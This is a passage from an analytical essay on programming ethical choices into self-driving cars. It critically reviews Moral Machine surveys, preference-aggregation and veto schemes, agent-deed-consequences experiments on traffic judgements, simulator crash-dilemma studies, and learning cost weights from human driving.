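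The equality option had an unfair advantage because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray corrected the wording in a second study of 843 Americans. This time 61.1 per cent chose to treat young and old equally, and 38.8 per cent chose to save the young. But 81.6 per cent still wanted the car to save the larger number of people.

The Moral Machine team replied that its website had already given people a way to express a preference for equality. After a session, 585,531 visitors could correct a summary of their preferences by moving sliders, and more than 99 per cent moved at least one. The strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. They also point out that "equally" could mean either ignoring people's characteristics or choosing at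 random, which would kill the larger group about half the time.

In a logit model, the 96.1 per cent in the two-option version implies a weight of about 3.2 for youth, which would dominate most other features. Yet most people in the corrected study wanted that weight to be zero. A forced choice can show which age group people favour if age has to count, but not whether they think it should count.

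### Letting the model vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, learned a model of society's preferences from the choices 1.3 million people made in the Moral Machine. When a car faces a dilemma, the system predicts what these people would prefer and combines those preferences into one decision. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) describes this last step as applying a voting rule to whichever options the dilemma offers.

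The choice of voting rule can change the outcome. Suppose the model scores swerving 0.2 points above staying for each of two voters, and 1.0 point below it for a third. Under majority voting, swerving wins two to one. Averaging the three differences gives −0.2, so the car stays. Unlike majority voting, averaging takes into account how strongly people feel, but it assumes that a point on one person's scale means the same as a point on another's.

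### An ethical goal function

*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to estimate weights for a car. It uses augmented utilitarianism, a framework that Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester proposed in 2019. Augmented utilitarianism scores features of the action and of the people involved as well as the resulting welfare, so duties and character can count, and society is meant to revise the scores over time. The framework provides the form of the scoring function, but the numbers come from people's judgements, so the framework alone does not determine what is right.

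Gros and colleagues used six features: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, environmental harm, and "fair innings" (how much of a normal lifespan the victim has already had). Each feature had four levels. For physical harm, these were none, minor injury, severe injury, and death.

The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78 per cent of them students, and discarded the data of two who failed checks. Each participant answered 24 questions drawn at random from a set of 30. Each question described in words two actions the car could take. Participants could decline to choose, but did so only 3.4 per cent of the time. Twelve of the 30 questions were "critical", meaning that both actions led to a severe injury or a death. The other 18 were "non-critical", with a minor injury at worst.

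No question set severe harm against minor harm, because Gros and colleagues expected physical harm to drown out everything else. They dealt with such cases by a rule:

1. If one action causes severe injury or death and the other does not, take the other.
2. If both do, take the action with the higher score on the critical weights.
3. If neither does, take the action with the higher score on the non-critical weights.

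Step 1 gives avoiding severe harm absolute priority over law, age, responsibility and the environment. This rule is based on a pilot study, not on choices in the main experiment.

Gros and colleagues estimated separate logit models for the critical and non-critical questions. Only the differences between levels of a feature affect a comparison, so the table shows how much the score changes when a feature gets worse.

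| Feature | Change | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury to death | −1.15 | |
| Physical harm | None to minor injury | | −1.12 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress to severe trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
| Responsibility | Victim fully responsible to not responsible | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Fair innings | Victim over 80 to a child | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Legality | Legal to severe violation | −1.87 | −1.01 |
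| Environment | Minimal to high impact | −0.60 | −0.66 |

Responsibility, age and legality all had larger effects when lives were at stake. But with the critical weights, the model surprisingly predicts that 67 per cent of people would have a car obey the law and kill someone rather than run a red light and leave that person severely injured, with everything else equal. The death lowers an option's score by 1.15 points more than the injury does, but running the red light lowers it by 1.87, so the lawful option scores 0.72 higher.

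The participants probably did not mean this. When asked which features a car should always consider, all of them named physical harm and only 13 per cent named legality. The weights are also erratic. In critical cases, a minor infraction such as briefly entering a bus lane has a larger penalty (−1.71) than speeding in a residential area (−1.24).

The design partly explains these results. The critical model has 23 parameters, but the 12 questions yield only 12 percentages of people choosing one action over the other. The rest of the information comes from the few people who declined to choose. Many estimates were also too strongly correlated for the data to separate, including 13 pairs in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one. Gros and colleagues therefore cut each model to about 14 parameters before testing its predictions.

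### How good is 63.8 per cent?

Gros and colleagues tested the simplified models by five-fold cross-validation. They estimated the weights from four fifths of the choices, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. On average, the models correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, ranging from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent.

Random guessing would get 50 per cent. Perfect prediction is out of reach because participants disagreed. Gros and colleagues measured agreement at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. If each action was about equally popular overall, two people answering the same question disagreed roughly 36 per cent of the time, and a model that makes the same prediction for everybody could be right at most about 77 per cent of the time. By that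 standard, the models achieved at least half of the possible improvement over guessing.

A simpler rule, such as always choosing the action with less physical harm or the more lawful one, might have predicted the choices as well. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much the six features add. The test also seems to have used the same 30 questions for estimation and prediction, since each part contained 417 or 418 choices, which fits a random split of the answers. If so, the 63.8 per cent measures how well the models predict further answers to questions already used in estimation.

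Gros and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and propose improving the function through a "socio-technological feedback loop" with four parts. Design turns public preferences into rules for the car. In development, engineers build and test those rules. Operation covers what happens on the road, and governance keeps the rules within the law while allowing them to change. The next step would be to show people the car's decisions in simulations, along with the reasons for them. If people kept objecting, the researchers would add features or let features interact.

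This loop could catch mistakes such as the lawful death, since participants would see the result and could reject it. It resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people revise a principle after seeing what it implies. But it would not by itself settle whose objections should count when participants disagree, as they did here.

### Preferences that the law rules out

Some weights may accurately reflect people's choices and still be unacceptable as rules for cars. In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules for unavoidable crashes. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's participants did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. That excludes the preferences for the young, the fit, women and people of high status,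 as well as the fair-innings feature in the Dutch study. The Dutch participants were uneasy about judging by age, though it affected their choices.

Awad and colleagues argue that a government that refuses to give children priority will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not claim that governments must follow public opinion, and in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, the team writes that reported preferences do not necessarily make for wise or just policy. Furey and Hill are not reassured, since the Noothigattu team said its system could arguably "make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas". That system turns votes into decisions, so it does more than start a discussion.

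The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine useless, comparing it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. He also objects that lay preferences cannot override the law on killing innocent people. Paulo and colleagues reply that laws change, and that in a democracy public preferences can properly inform those changes as long as the result respects constitutional rights. A preference is not immoral merely because it conflicts with current law, which may itself be unjust.

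Paulo and colleagues would give majority opinion a decisive role in working out what public morality is, except where the majority turns against an identifiable minority. If 70 per cent of a population were elderly and voted for cars to spare the elderly, the vote would deserve little respect. They treat preference data as evidence for lawmakers to weigh. They still need a principle for deciding which majorities to discount, and deriving one from a survey would face Hume's problem of getting norms from facts.

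An engineer could comply with the German rule by setting the weight for age to zero. This is straightforward with the Moral Machine, which varied its features at random, so removing one should leave the other weights much the same. It is harder with the Dutch data, because the estimates for child victims and for severe trauma had a correlation of 0.77 in the non-critical model. Removing age and re-estimating the model would therefore also change the weight for trauma.

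### Combining the weights of 137 countries

Carmakers sell the same software in many countries, whose people may want different weights. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, studied how a group that disagrees can decide which policies are acceptable. In one test, they treated 137 countries as the voters and used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate 24 weights for each country from its Moral Machine answers. They then generated 100 random policies, each a list of 24 numbers, and calculated how well each policy matched each country's weights.

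Dong and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting a policy: too few voters approve of it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better policy is available. A simple majority threshold deals only with the lack of support. To protect minorities as well, they let a bloc of countries veto a policy if none of them approves of it and

size of the bloc ÷ number of countries that approve > 1 − share of policies that the whole bloc likes better

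Suppose 100 of the 137 countries approve of a policy and a bloc of 20 does not. The left side is 20/100, or 0.2, so the bloc can veto the policy if all its members prefer more than 80 of the 100 policies to it. A bloc of five would have to prefer more than 95. Small groups can therefore block only policies that all their members rank near the bottom. A group larger than the number of approving countries can block any policy that all its members reject.

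Dong and colleagues ran 60 tests on the Moral Machine data. In every test, an earlier version of the veto, which compares the bloc with all the voters instead of only those who approve, accepted at least one policy that most countries rejected. The revised veto never accepted such a policy, and in at least half the tests, every policy it accepted had the approval of at least about 61 per cent of countries.

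In the Moral Machine tests, majority voting never accepted a policy that a minority could have blocked under the earlier veto, although it often did in tests on allocating donor kidneys. Every Moral Machine test also contained at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. When Dong and colleagues added their requirement about clearly better policies, only unanimously approved ones remained. This suggests that the countries differ more in the strength of their preferences than in their direction.

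The approvals, however, were simulated, and no government or public was asked what it would accept. In half the tests, each country "approved" the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies that best matched its weights, however poor the match. In the rest, it approved any policy that matched its preferred choice in more than half of the dilemmas where its weights strongly favoured one option. Each country also counted as one voter regardless of population, and its weights hid disagreement among its own people. Even if every country really did agree on sparing the young, doing so would still break the German rule.

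### Certain deaths and small risks

The Moral Machine's scenarios assumed that a car could identify who was a child and predict with certainty who would die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. One of them, Azim Shariff, replied in an interview with Inside Science that similar trade-offs arise in ordinary traffic. A car's exact position in its lane hardly matters on any one trip, but over billions of trips it affects whether more cyclists or more passengers die. The team calls this the "statistical trolley problem".

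That reply assumes that people would judge small risks the same way as certain deaths. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied judgements about risk directly. They showed people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and asked them to slide it left or right to one of 99 positions. The chance of a collision was very small, and lowest in the middle. Moving the car towards one road user raised the chance of hitting them and lowered the chance of hitting the other. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

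Suppose an empty self-driving car is between a car with five people and a car with one, and in the middle it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each. The expected number of deaths is six per million trips. If moving away from the fuller car changes the chances to 0.6 and 1.7 in a million, crashes become more likely, but expected deaths fall to 5 × 0.6 + 1.7 = 4.7 per million trips. A person who wanted only to avoid crashes would therefore leave the car in the middle, while someone who also cared about the number of deaths might move it.

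On average, participants moved the car away from the larger group, but only by about nine of the 99 positions when five people were on one side and one on the other. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a driver travelling alone, even though a collision would have been equally fatal to both. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others.

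People who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car chose much the same positions, accepting a greater risk of death to protect a larger group. Krügel and Uhl infer that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found may be weaker when people face risks instead of certain death. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked participants where the car should drive, not whether they would buy it. People in the earlier surveys also approved of sacrificing themselves, and favoured protecting themselves only when asked about buying a car.

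The initial sample was representative, but only 1,807 of the 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part. They may differ from the general public, especially in how well they reason about probabilities. Every collision was fatal and no position saved time, so their choices provide no basis for weighing a small risk of injury against several minutes' delay, as the case of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines requires.

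## Judging the driver, the deed and the outcome

Judgements of everyday driving could help designers weigh small risks against delay, but people who judge a driver also consider motive and outcome. Speeding up at a yellow light seems more forgivable in someone taking an injured child to hospital than in someone showing off, and worse in either case if there is a crash. The agent-deed-consequences (ADC) model is an attempt to describe how people combine these considerations, and its supporters hope to use data on such judgements to program self-driving cars.

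### Three evaluations in one judgement

Dubljević and Eric Racine introduced the model in 2014. According to Dubljević, people judge a situation by combining quick, intuitive evaluations of the agent's character and intentions (A), the deed (D) and the consequences (C). Each evaluation can be positive or negative. People approve of an ambulance driver who means well (A+), drives carefully (D+) and delivers a burned patient who then recovers (C+), and they condemn a terrorist who rams pedestrians and kills several.

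The three components correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism). Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, argue that this explains why each theory has some intuitive appeal. Their experiments, which were not about traffic, involved 152 professional philosophers and 1,314 people with no training in ethics.

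The model makes a firm prediction only when all three evaluations agree, as they do in two of the eight possible combinations. Difficult decisions in traffic usually fall among the other six. Dubljević writes that good intentions and a good result can make breaking a rule acceptable. But in Sattler, Dubljević and Racine's *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (2023), neither character nor outcome appeared to matter once the deed was bad. Both results are compatible with the model because it doesn't specify how much each component counts. Researchers have to estimate those weights from experiments, just as they estimated the logit weights for crash dilemmas from surveys.

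### When nobody is driving

Dubljević thinks a car needs only "functional equivalents" of intentions and duties, and does not claim that software can have either. For the deed, the car would check whether a manoeuvre complies with traffic law. For the consequences, it would limit the number of people hurt. For the agent, it would rely on the same transponders that Dubljević proposes for marking attackers. Law-abiding people would count as "friend", harmless lawbreakers as "neutral" or "unknown", and people doing serious harm as "enemy". A broken-down vehicle would transmit "malfunctioning", and the cars behind it could then cross a no-passing line if this caused no immediate harm. This signal has nothing to do with character, and an aggregate-welfare algorithm could use it equally well.

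In *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (2025), Cecchini and Dubljević sort a self-driving car's decisions into driving style, compliance with traffic rules, and distribution of risk, and propose separate ethical settings for each. The last column below applies their categories to the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines.

| Component | Human driver | Self-driving car | Behind the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
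| Agent | Character and intentions | Driving style | Does the car hang back or crowd the cyclist? |
| Deed | Obeying or breaking a traffic rule | Compliance with traffic rules | Does it cross the lines? |
| Consequences | Safe arrival or collision | Distribution of risk | How much danger do the cyclist, the passenger and oncoming drivers each face? |

An engineer who added up the three components could easily count the same thing more than once. For example, passing a cyclist very closely is inconsiderate and dangerous, and it is also illegal wherever the law sets a minimum passing distance.

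Driving style can stand in for character because people infer character from conduct. In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (2017), participants watched agents make good or bad choices, and rated the kindness of those who chose well at 0.73 and of those who chose badly at 0.33. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, accept that self-driving cars are not moral agents as humans are, but suggest that observers make similar inferences from how a car accelerates, brakes and treats others. A little direct evidence for this comes from a preliminary simulator study, cited by Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, in which people's trust in a self-driving car depended on whether it drove aggressively or prudently.

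### A yellow light on the way to school

In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiment applying the ADC model to traffic, using two everyday stories. In the intersection story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school after a minor car accident. In the pet story, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital. He either obeys or ignores a stop sign, and either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

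Each component has two options, so each story has eight versions. The researchers recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, mainly in North America. They excluded 32 of the 306 people who finished the survey for giving the same answer to every item in a set of questions, which left 274. Each philosopher read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how morally acceptable the driver's action was from 1 to 10, once for themselves and once for society. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers averaged them.

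All three components affected the ratings. Across both stories, obeying the rule raised the average by 2.7 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. The deed therefore had the largest effect, as Pflanzer and colleagues had tentatively predicted.

The statistical model explained about 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of the intersection story but only about 8 per cent for the pet story, where its results were not significant. When Pflanzer and colleagues dropped the pet story and repeated the analysis, character mattered about as much as the deed, with average differences of 2.4 and 2.5 points respectively. The finding that people care most about the deed therefore depends on including the pet story, which the researchers acknowledge may not have conveyed the three components effectively.

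Pflanzer and colleagues also expected the virtue ethicists among the raters to give more weight to character, the deontologists to rules and the utilitarians to outcomes. They found no such differences, and suggest that moral judgements of traffic may have a universal core. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević concludes from the agreement between these groups that "we can generalize the findings".

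However, the study was poorly suited to detecting disagreement. A computer sorted the philosophers into three groups by their answers to a questionnaire. The 159 labelled virtue ethicists agreed strongly with nearly everything. They rated the importance of utilitarian considerations at 5.93 out of 7, higher than the 5.53 given by the 78 labelled utilitarians. Only 37 were labelled deontologists. Each philosopher also rated just two stories, too few to estimate how much one person cares about each of three components.

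### Why the weights do not simply add up

Pflanzer and colleagues propose giving each component a value from 0 to 1 in a car's software, along with a relative weight. The simplest way to combine them would be to add up the weighted values, but the ratings of the intersection story do not quite fit a sum:

| | Speeds up | Stops | Gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 | 1.80 |
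| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 | 3.18 |

If the effects were additive, the caring parent who stops would get 2.87 points, plus 1.72 for good character and 1.80 for obeying the rule, or 6.39. The actual average was 7.77, so a formula that matches all four averages needs an extra term:

rating = 2.87 + 1.72·A + 1.80·D + 1.38·A·D

A is 1 for the caring parent and 0 for the abusive one, and D is 1 for stopping and 0 for speeding up. The final term is an interaction, which means the effect of one component depends on the other. Character also interacted with the outcome, since a good outcome added 0.8 points for a bad driver and 2.1 for a good one.

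Fixed additive weights therefore miss a small part of the judgement. The best additive formula is off by only about a third of a point on each of the four averages. Multiplying works better than adding, since stopping raises the rating by similar factors for both parents, 1.6 for the abusive one and 1.7 for the caring one. Some of the interaction may simply reflect how people use a ten-point scale.

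Because of the interaction, a car that chooses whichever action would get the highest rating would obey the law more strictly for kind passengers than for cruel ones, although other people at the junction face the same danger either way. The passenger's character is the same whatever the car does, so in an additive formula it cancels out and cannot affect the choice. With the interaction term, character can affect the choice because it changes how many points stopping adds. Suppose that stopping would make the child late, and that this would lower the rating by 2.5 points. With the caring parent aboard, stopping would add 3.18 points, which outweighs the loss, so the car would stop. With the abusive parent aboard, it would add only 1.80, so the car would speed up.

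This happens because acceptability ratings do not measure which action people would choose. The philosophers evaluated a driver's behaviour, and each read only one version of the story, so none of them compared stopping with speeding up and said which the parent should do.

### The same stories with different results

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues later gave slightly adapted versions of both stories to 457 ethicists, whom they recruited through a bioethics journal. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-animated clips. These are the average ratings:

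| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | 5.01 | 5.97 |
| Bad character | 3.95 | 2.25 |
| Obeys the rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Breaks the rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

People who read the stories rated breaking the rule 1.4 points higher than obeying it, the opposite of the 2025 result. People who watched the clips preferred obedience but hardly distinguished between a safe arrival and a collision. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the reversal. They suggest that readers may have considered the offences minor or justified, or found them less noticeable than the driver's character and the outcome.

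An engineer who used these averages as additive weights would get three different cars. With the 2025 figures, the car would obey the rule and have a minor collision rather than break it and arrive safely, because obedience is worth 2.7 points and a good outcome only 1.1. With the 2026 text figures, the car would break the rule even when this achieved nothing. With the video figures, it would obey the rule and give little weight to whether it crashed. Few people would want any of these cars, and they differ this much even though the studies used nearly the same stories.

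Cecchini and colleagues also tested 146 students with no formal background in moral philosophy. They watched 15 clips from five stories in a room with a 360-degree screen. In one of the new stories, a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital finds a cow crossing the road. In another, a driver has to give way to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. When the students rated how acceptable each clip was to them personally, good character added 3.3 points, obeying the rule 0.9 and avoiding a collision 0.7.

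Character was the only component with a consistent effect across both groups and every format. But the researchers showed bad character in the two original stories through cruelty to a child or a dog, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated its effect. Participants rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was "in the situation", so some may have been rating the cruelty as well as the driving. The researchers did not test whether a milder difference, such as braking gently or abruptly, would matter nearly as much.

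Cecchini and colleagues' evidence that different schools of ethics agree is better than the 2025 evidence, because their groups of deontologists, virtue ethicists and consequentialists were almost equal in size. They again found no significant differences in how the groups weighed the components. But an engineer still couldn't use this agreement to decide how much a traffic rule should count, because the ethicists' average preference reversed when they watched the story instead of reading it.

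### Moral luck

Suppose two drivers speed up at the same yellow light with the same chance of hitting someone, and only one of them crashes. Many people would judge that driver more harshly, although the two differed only in luck. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether the harsher judgement is ever justified.

Everyone who rated the traffic stories already knew how they ended. Pflanzer and colleagues consider this an important limitation because a self-driving car must decide before it knows the outcome. Knowing about a crash may also make people think worse of the driver's character, so the experiments may not measure the agent and the consequences separately.

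Designers could try to remove luck by multiplying the effect of a collision by its probability. Using the 2025 averages, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a minor collision would lower an action's rating by about 0.001 points, compared with 2.7 points for breaking the rule. This assumes that people's disapproval of a risk is proportional to its probability, which none of these experiments tested. Cecchini and Dubljević's taxonomy replaces outcomes with the distribution of risk, which suits a planner better, but the ratings do not provide weights for it.

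Observers may also be unfair to drivers because, as Pflanzer and colleagues point out, people tend to explain a stranger's accident by the stranger's faults and underestimate the circumstances. They nonetheless defend asking observers, because bystanders and regulators will judge self-driving cars from the outside too. That is a good reason to use observers' ratings to predict how the public will react to a car's behaviour, but a weaker reason to let the ratings decide what the car should do.

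Dubljević wants to give people's judgements some moral authority. He argues that evidence that people judge as the model describes, using intuitions from all three traditions, is reason to presume the model morally sound until critics show what is wrong with it. To answer Hume's objection to deriving norms from facts, he appeals to the principle, usually attributed to Kant, that "ought implies can". Facts about people can limit their duties, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but this doesn't help at a yellow light, where the car can either stop or speed up. Moral luck also weakens the presumption. Pflanzer and colleagues say that people should judge a car's decision only by its expected consequences, which corrects people's actual judgements by a standard that did not come from the ratings.

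### Should a car judge character?

A car might need to assess other drivers even if nobody programs it to judge them morally. Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević want it to distinguish a distracted driver, whom it should avoid, from a malicious one, whom it may need to block. They suggest four sources of information:

- the type of vehicle, such as an ambulance or a car reported stolen
- the driver's record of past incidents
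- the ethical settings of other self-driving cars, if owners can choose them
- driving style, such as weaving through traffic or letting others merge

They consider driving style the best of these for privacy, but note that it can mislead. A driver who weaves through traffic honking may be reckless or taking someone to an emergency department.

Much of this information is useful without any moral judgement. A weaving car is more likely to hit somebody whether its driver is selfish, drunk or desperate, so a planner that only minimised expected harm would also keep its distance. Character matters separately only if the self-driving car gives a bad driver's safety less weight, as Dubljević proposes for attackers. Misjudging a driver would then be more serious, because the car could expose an innocent person to extra danger based on a few seconds of odd driving.

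If cars shared their ethical settings, anyone who could read the signal would know which cars yield. This would defeat Arfini and colleagues' plan to keep other drivers uncertain.

A passenger's character is harder for a car to assess. A driverless taxi may have a customer's destination and payment details, but these don't show whether the customer is a caring parent, and a passenger has no driving style to observe. The car would need information about the passenger's private life, which Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević themselves object to using. They argue that cars should evaluate people only as drivers, passengers or pedestrians, and not by their morality outside traffic, their job, their gender or their appearance. By this standard, a car should ignore the cruelty to children and animals that strongly affected the ratings.

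A self-driving car sometimes needs information about how urgent a trip is. Pflanzer and colleagues imagine a drug dealer carrying illegal goods who drives a bleeding child to hospital. People may disagree about how to judge the dealer, but the child needs a doctor just as urgently as if a nurse were driving. A passenger in a self-driving car could report a medical emergency, and the car could then accept slightly more risk or delay to others without any assessment of the passenger's character. Some passengers would lie about emergencies to get to work faster, so the car or its operator would need a way to check these reports.

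## Learning from how people drive

In the ADC experiments, people judged somebody else's driving. Data on people's own driving depend less on how a researcher words a question, but they reflect reflexes, habits and mistakes as well as values.

### Crash dilemmas in simulators

Real crash dilemmas are too rare and dangerous to study on the road, so researchers stage them in simulators. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) describes an early virtual-reality experiment in which 189 people drove a virtual car towards two lanes and chose one. When one lane held one adult and the other held two, four or six, no more than 12 drivers hit the larger group. Drivers also tended to spare the young. Children's smaller size does not fully explain this, since most drivers also spared a child when the alternative was a kneeling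 adult.

Some scenes put one adult on the pavement and a group in the road. Most drivers mounted the pavement to save the group, especially if it had three or more members. Driving on the pavement is illegal in Germany, where the team worked, but this had surprisingly little effect on the drivers' choices. In the Dutch survey by Gros and colleagues, however, illegality mattered a lot.

In another set of scenes, one lane led over a cliff and the other contained between two and seven people. About half the drivers chose the cliff even to save the smallest groups, and most did so for groups of five or more. The people whom Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them in this way. But driving off a virtual cliff does the driver no harm, and some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. One of them drove into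 the group to stop the car, expecting to injure people but not to kill them.

Faulhaber and colleagues chose virtual reality because written dilemmas leave out much of the context. The medium may well affect people's answers. The ethicists in Cecchini and colleagues' study preferred breaking a traffic rule when they read a story, but obeying it when they watched the same story. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* (Wang, Miller and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Pradhan and colleagues in which 68.75 per cent of survey answers were utilitarian, compared with 43.75 per cent of choices in a simulator. These percentages equal 11/16 and 7/16, so the gap could come from as few as four people out of 16.

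In *Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars*, Lucifora, Grasso and colleagues (2020) compared rapid and considered choices in virtual reality. The 84 participants, all Italian students and 74 of them women, used a headset, a steering wheel and pedals. As each student drove along a straight road, a child ran out. The student could carry on and hit the child, swerve right into three pedestrians on the pavement, or swerve left into two road workers. Later the student reached a similar scene elsewhere, but this time the simulation paused while the experimenter listed the three options and asked whom the student would sacrifice, and why.

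While driving, 92 per cent of participants hit the child. With the simulation paused, 35 per cent chose to hit the child and 61 per cent chose to hit the two workers. Three quarters of those who chose the workers explained that they thought the child and the three pedestrians were a family. A car that copied the rapid decisions would therefore hit the child, and one that followed the majority of the considered decisions would hit the workers.

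Lucifora and colleagues conclude that people in an emergency react mainly on utilitarian principles. This is doubtful. Hitting the child killed the fewest people, but it was also the result of braking in a straight line. They acknowledge that holding course was the least risky option for the driver. In a 2020 simulator study that Wang and colleagues cite, drivers had about two seconds to react and 57 per cent did nothing, which in that study was the non-utilitarian choice. Most drivers in both studies may simply have kept going straight, and whether this looked utilitarian depended on where the researchers had put the victims.

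Time pressure may not fully explain the difference between the two scenes either. Everyone drove first and then reflected, and in the paused scene, unlike the driving one, the experimenter spelled out who would die.

Wang and colleagues looked for reflexes by varying which way a driver had to steer. Their 31 American students used a desktop simulator with the brake and accelerator disabled. A bus and a truck approached in the opposite lane, one behind the other. Two seconds before they reached the student, the rear vehicle pulled out to overtake and blocked the student's lane. The researchers counted avoiding the bus as utilitarian. A student could avoid it by swerving right or carrying straight on when the truck pulled out, but had to swerve left, towards the truck, when the bus pulled out.

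| Time from first seeing the vehicles | Avoided the bus when the truck pulled out | Avoided the bus when the bus pulled out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people make more utilitarian choices when they have more time. The results fit this conclusion when the truck pulled out, but not when the bus did. Every student also went through the scenes in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. The direction of the swerve had a larger effect than time. On average, students avoided the bus 80 per cent of the time when the truck pulled out and 40 per cent when the bus did. A student who always swerved right, without considering the passengers, would have looked utilitarian in half the scenes. The bus also had no visible passengers. An engineer who treated these recordings as evidence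 of values might program a car to copy a habit of swerving right.

### Copying actions and inferring costs

Recordings from real roads are far more plentiful than simulator data, and nearly all of them show ordinary traffic. Engineers can learn from them in two main ways.

Imitation learning copies the action a driver took in each situation. Training adjusts a neural network, π, to make its actions as close as possible to the recorded ones:

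minimise Σ (π(sₜ) − aₜ)², summed over every recorded moment t

Here sₜ is the situation at moment t and aₜ is what the driver did. Engineers do not need to know why the driver did it.

This formula gives poor results when drivers disagree. Suppose seven out of ten drivers wait behind the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines, and the other three move three metres left to overtake. The total error is smallest when the car moves 0.9 metres left, which no driver did and which leaves too little room to pass. Engineers can avoid this by having the network predict several paths, with a probability for each. They must then decide whether the car should always wait, as most drivers do, or cross the lines three times out of ten.

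Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what drivers did to a cost function that would make it the best choice. A common version assumes that drivers are more likely to take paths that cost them less:

P(path) = exp(−cost(path)) ÷ Σ exp(−cost(m)), summed over every path m the driver could have taken

This method uses the logit model from the survey research, with costs in place of scores and recorded manoeuvres in place of answers. An engineer lists features that might matter to drivers, such as time, comfort and distance from other vehicles. A computer then searches for the feature weights that make the recorded paths most probable, and a planner can use those weights to evaluate new paths.

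### How speeding becomes a norm

Either method can turn a bad habit into a standard. If drivers usually do 60 kilometres an hour on a road where the limit is 50, a car trained to imitate them will also do 60.

For inverse reinforcement learning, suppose an engineer assumes that drivers care about time and the speed limit:

cost of one kilometre = 3600 ÷ v + w × (v − 50), for any speed v of at least 50

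The first term is the travel time in seconds. The weight w is how many seconds of delay a driver would accept to avoid exceeding the limit by one more kilometre an hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that drivers always choose the speed with the lowest total. At 60 kilometres an hour, going one kilometre an hour faster saves about one second per kilometre, so 60 has the lowest total only if w is 1. The total is then 72 at 50 kilometres an hour, 70 at 60, and 70.4 at 65.

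A planner with this weight will break the limit whenever the road is clear, even if the drivers in the recordings believe that speeding is wrong. It will also go too fast on other roads. Where the limit is 30 and the penalty starts at 30, the speed that minimises the cost function is still 60. Real drivers slow down on such streets, often for reasons that the function leaves out, such as children on the pavement.

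The engineer may also have misunderstood why drivers speed. Suppose they speed partly because other people tailgate them if they don't, and that each kilometre an hour below the speed of the traffic bothers them as much as losing half a second. If the traffic is doing 60, a driver with any weight from 1 to 1.5 will prefer to do 60 too. Yet a driver whose weight is above 1.44 would keep to the limit on an empty road. The engineer cannot tell from recordings made in traffic whether drivers care little about the limit or dislike being tailgated.

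### Whose driving to learn from

Recordings show only how people drive, so somebody must decide which drivers the car ought to resemble. In the speeding example, this decision changes the weight:

| Drivers in the recordings | Usual speed where the limit is 50 | Weight on each km/h over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 1.00 |
| Careful | 55 | 1.19 |
| Lawful | 50 | At least 1.44 |

Lawful drivers reveal only a minimum, because any higher weight would also keep them at 50.

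A car that learns from the average driver will fit in with the traffic, but it will also learn from people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If it learns only from lawful drivers, it may hold up everyone behind it, as it would on the road with double yellow lines. The law can be more flexible, as in Britain, where the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist doing 10 miles an hour or less if the road is clear.

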